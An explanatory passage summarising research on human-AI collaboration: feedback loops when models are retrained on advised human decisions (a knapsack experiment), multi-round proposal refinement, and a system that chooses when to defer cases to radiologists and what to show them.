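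The quality of the decisions people make with advice depends on the quality of the advice. A stable point occurs where these decisions are, on average, as good as the advice. There can be several such points, and which one a company reaches may depend on how good its first model was.

Sühr and colleagues asked people to choose from 18 items to pack the most value into a bag with a weight limit. They analysed results from 1,289 of the 1,408 people who finished. People without advice reached 90.9% of the best possible value. Those advised by a model that reached 72% by itself achieved 89.4%, and those advised by a model that reached 92% achieved 92.6%. The researchers estimate that performance would settle at around 92% if the model were repeatedly retrained.

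A straight line through those two results suggests that repeated retraining would reach the stable point quickly. With the 72% model, people produce decisions worth 89.4%. With a model that copies those decisions perfectly, they would reach about 92.2%, and with the next model about 92.6%. In this task, a poor first model does little lasting damage, because people mostly ignore bad advice. But they also ignored some good advice, sometimes submitting their own solution when it was worse than the AI's, even though they could see the value of both. Always choosing the better one would have raised the stable point.

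Sühr and colleagues trained all six of their models on perfect solutions, not on participants' answers, so they did not run the loop itself. A model that had learned people's typical mistakes might be harder for people to correct. People packing a bag can also check an answer by adding up numbers, which a doctor can't do with a diagnosis. The researchers recommend that companies verify at least some of the decisions they train on, for example by asking outside experts or following up patients.

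*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) studies systems in which a person proposes a set of possible answers and an AI refines it. The AI should keep the right answer if the person has included it and add it if they have not. In a single exchange, the person commits before the AI responds, so stored proposals are a fair guide to new ones. Over several rounds, each AI reply can influence the person's next proposal, so designers can no longer calibrate the AI on stored proposals.

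In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) compare their problem to performative prediction. They cite Bondi and colleagues' finding that people did better when they knew an AI had deferred but could not see its prediction. For each case, their system therefore chooses whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine the person's answer with the AI's. It uses records of people working with an AI to learn how they respond, and can adjust to a new cost of asking a person without retraining. In tests that included real records of radiologists using AI, it did about as well as the alternatives or better.

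The records must include responses to each kind of message the system might show. Gao and colleagues also assume that a person's response depends on the case and the message, but not on how many other cases the system sends them. If asking a person becomes cheaper, the system will send people more cases, but it will still predict the same answers from a radiologist who now reads twice as many scans.
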